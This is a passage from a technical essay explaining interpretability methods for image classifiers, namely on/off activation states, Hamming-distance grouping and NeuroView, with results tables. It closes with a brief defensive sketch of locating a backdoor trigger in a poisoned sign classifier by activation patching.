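Recording which states occur is the most promising repair for utilization. *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision* (Chang, Kwon and Choi, 2024) uses the same on/off marks as NIST and compares two pictures by the number of neurons whose marks differ, called the Hamming distance. The distance between the states 1110 and 1100 is 1, and between 1110 and 0001 it is 4. In a convolutional layer, every grid position of every channel counts as a neuron, so each picture has one long state.

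Their method starts from one picture and finds the 5 to 10 pictures with the most similar states. It then looks for neurons with the same mark in this whole group and selects those whose marks are most unusual among the other pictures. Suppose three neurons behave like this:

| Neuron | On in the group | On in other pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 80 points |
| 2 | 0% | 90% | 90 points |
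| 3 | 100% | 95% | 5 points |

If the tester wants two neurons, the method selects neurons 2 and 1. The group's "Relaxed Decision Region" then includes every picture that turns neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off, whether neuron 3 is on or off. The researchers recommend selecting 9 to 15 neurons.

To evaluate the groups, they trained three networks only to tell cats from dogs and checked whether the regions collected pets of the same breed. The table gives the average share of pictures in a group that showed the starting picture's breed:

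| Grouping method | VGG19 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed Decision Region | 0.351 | 0.408 | 0.346 |
| Most similar on/off marks | 0.303 | 0.328 | 0.329 |
| Smallest angle between activations | 0.250 | 0.232 | 0.283 |
| Smallest ordinary distance between activations | 0.183 | 0.166 | 0.275 |

On/off marks grouped breeds better than either comparison of the full activations, so they contain information about what a picture shows. However, more than half of the pictures in the groups showed other breeds. The comparisons also left out an untrained network, which might group pets to some extent by colour and pose.

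Chang and colleagues also used the method to study errors. A network had labelled a French bulldog as a saluki, a breed of hound. They looked for marks that the picture shared with its nearest neighbours but not with other French bulldogs, and these pointed to long legs. This is much closer to a reason for one decision than a utilization score is. But the researchers did not change any of the selected neurons in these experiments, so the long legs are a plausible but untested cause.

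Counting the states discards which neurons are on, and the method needs that information. Suppose one batch produces the states 1110, 1100 and 1111 equally often, and another does the same with 1110, 0001 and 0100. Both have three states and a normalized entropy of 0.40. In the first batch, neurons 1 and 2 are always on, so the method could describe the pictures by them. In the second, no neuron has the same value in all three states.

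Comparing marks also reduces the sampling problem. When two states each occur once, a count records only that they differ, while the Hamming distance shows whether they differ in 1 neuron or 40. A few thousand pictures are also enough to estimate how often each neuron is on, even if no complete state repeats.

### Giving each state a known effect

Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021), in *NeuroView*, connect states to labels by rebuilding the network. They remove its last layer and send a value from every channel, in early and late layers alike, to one linear classifier. A smooth function first converts the channel's outputs to numbers between 0 and 1, and the method keeps the maximum or the average over the grid. These are softer than NIST's states, since an output of zero becomes 0.5 before this step. The score for a class is then

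class score = *w*₁*q*₁ + *w*₂*q*₂ + … + *b*

where each *q* is a channel's soft state, each *w* is its weight for that class, and *b* is a constant. If a channel has a soft state of 0.9 and a weight of 2 for "ballroom", it adds 1.8 to the ballroom score.

The rebuilt networks were about as accurate as the originals or more accurate. Accuracy at classifying ten kinds of place went from 92.9 to 94.0 per cent for VGG11, from 92.7 to 91.9 for ResNet50, and from 79.6 to 89.6 for AlexNet. Soft states therefore keep enough information for classification.

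Barberan and colleagues then used Network Dissection to find each channel's concept and added up the weights by concept. Chequered texture counted most in favour of "ballroom" and sky most against it, while sky counted most in favour of "barn". They compared this with the effect of removing one colour from the pictures. Removing blue left accuracy on ballrooms almost unchanged (88 to 89 per cent) and lowered it on barns from 94 to 77. This fits the role of sky. But removing green lowered accuracy on barns to 17 per cent, which no one would have expected from the list of concepts.

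A weight gives a channel's direct effect when all the other soft states stay the same. Changing an early channel also changes the channels after it, so its total effect can be quite different from its direct effect. If two channels always have the same soft state, the classifier can divide a weight between them in any way without changing a score.

NeuroView also explains the rebuilt network, which the researchers train from scratch, not the original. A buyer who suspects that a sign classifier is poisoned would learn little by training a replacement, since the replacement might not contain the planted behaviour. This matters less to someone designing a new classifier.

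Reducing NeuroView's states to a count would discard the weights, and with them the information about which label each channel supports.

For a finished network, a tester could combine shared states with patching. In the poisoned ResNet101, the tester would make pairs of stop-sign pictures that differ only in the Kelvin filter and find the channels whose marks change most consistently. Copying those channels' activations from the clean picture's run into the filtered picture's run should restore the label "stop" more often than copying the same number of random channels. That result would show which channels carry the trigger's effect, even if both sets of pictures had the same utilization score.
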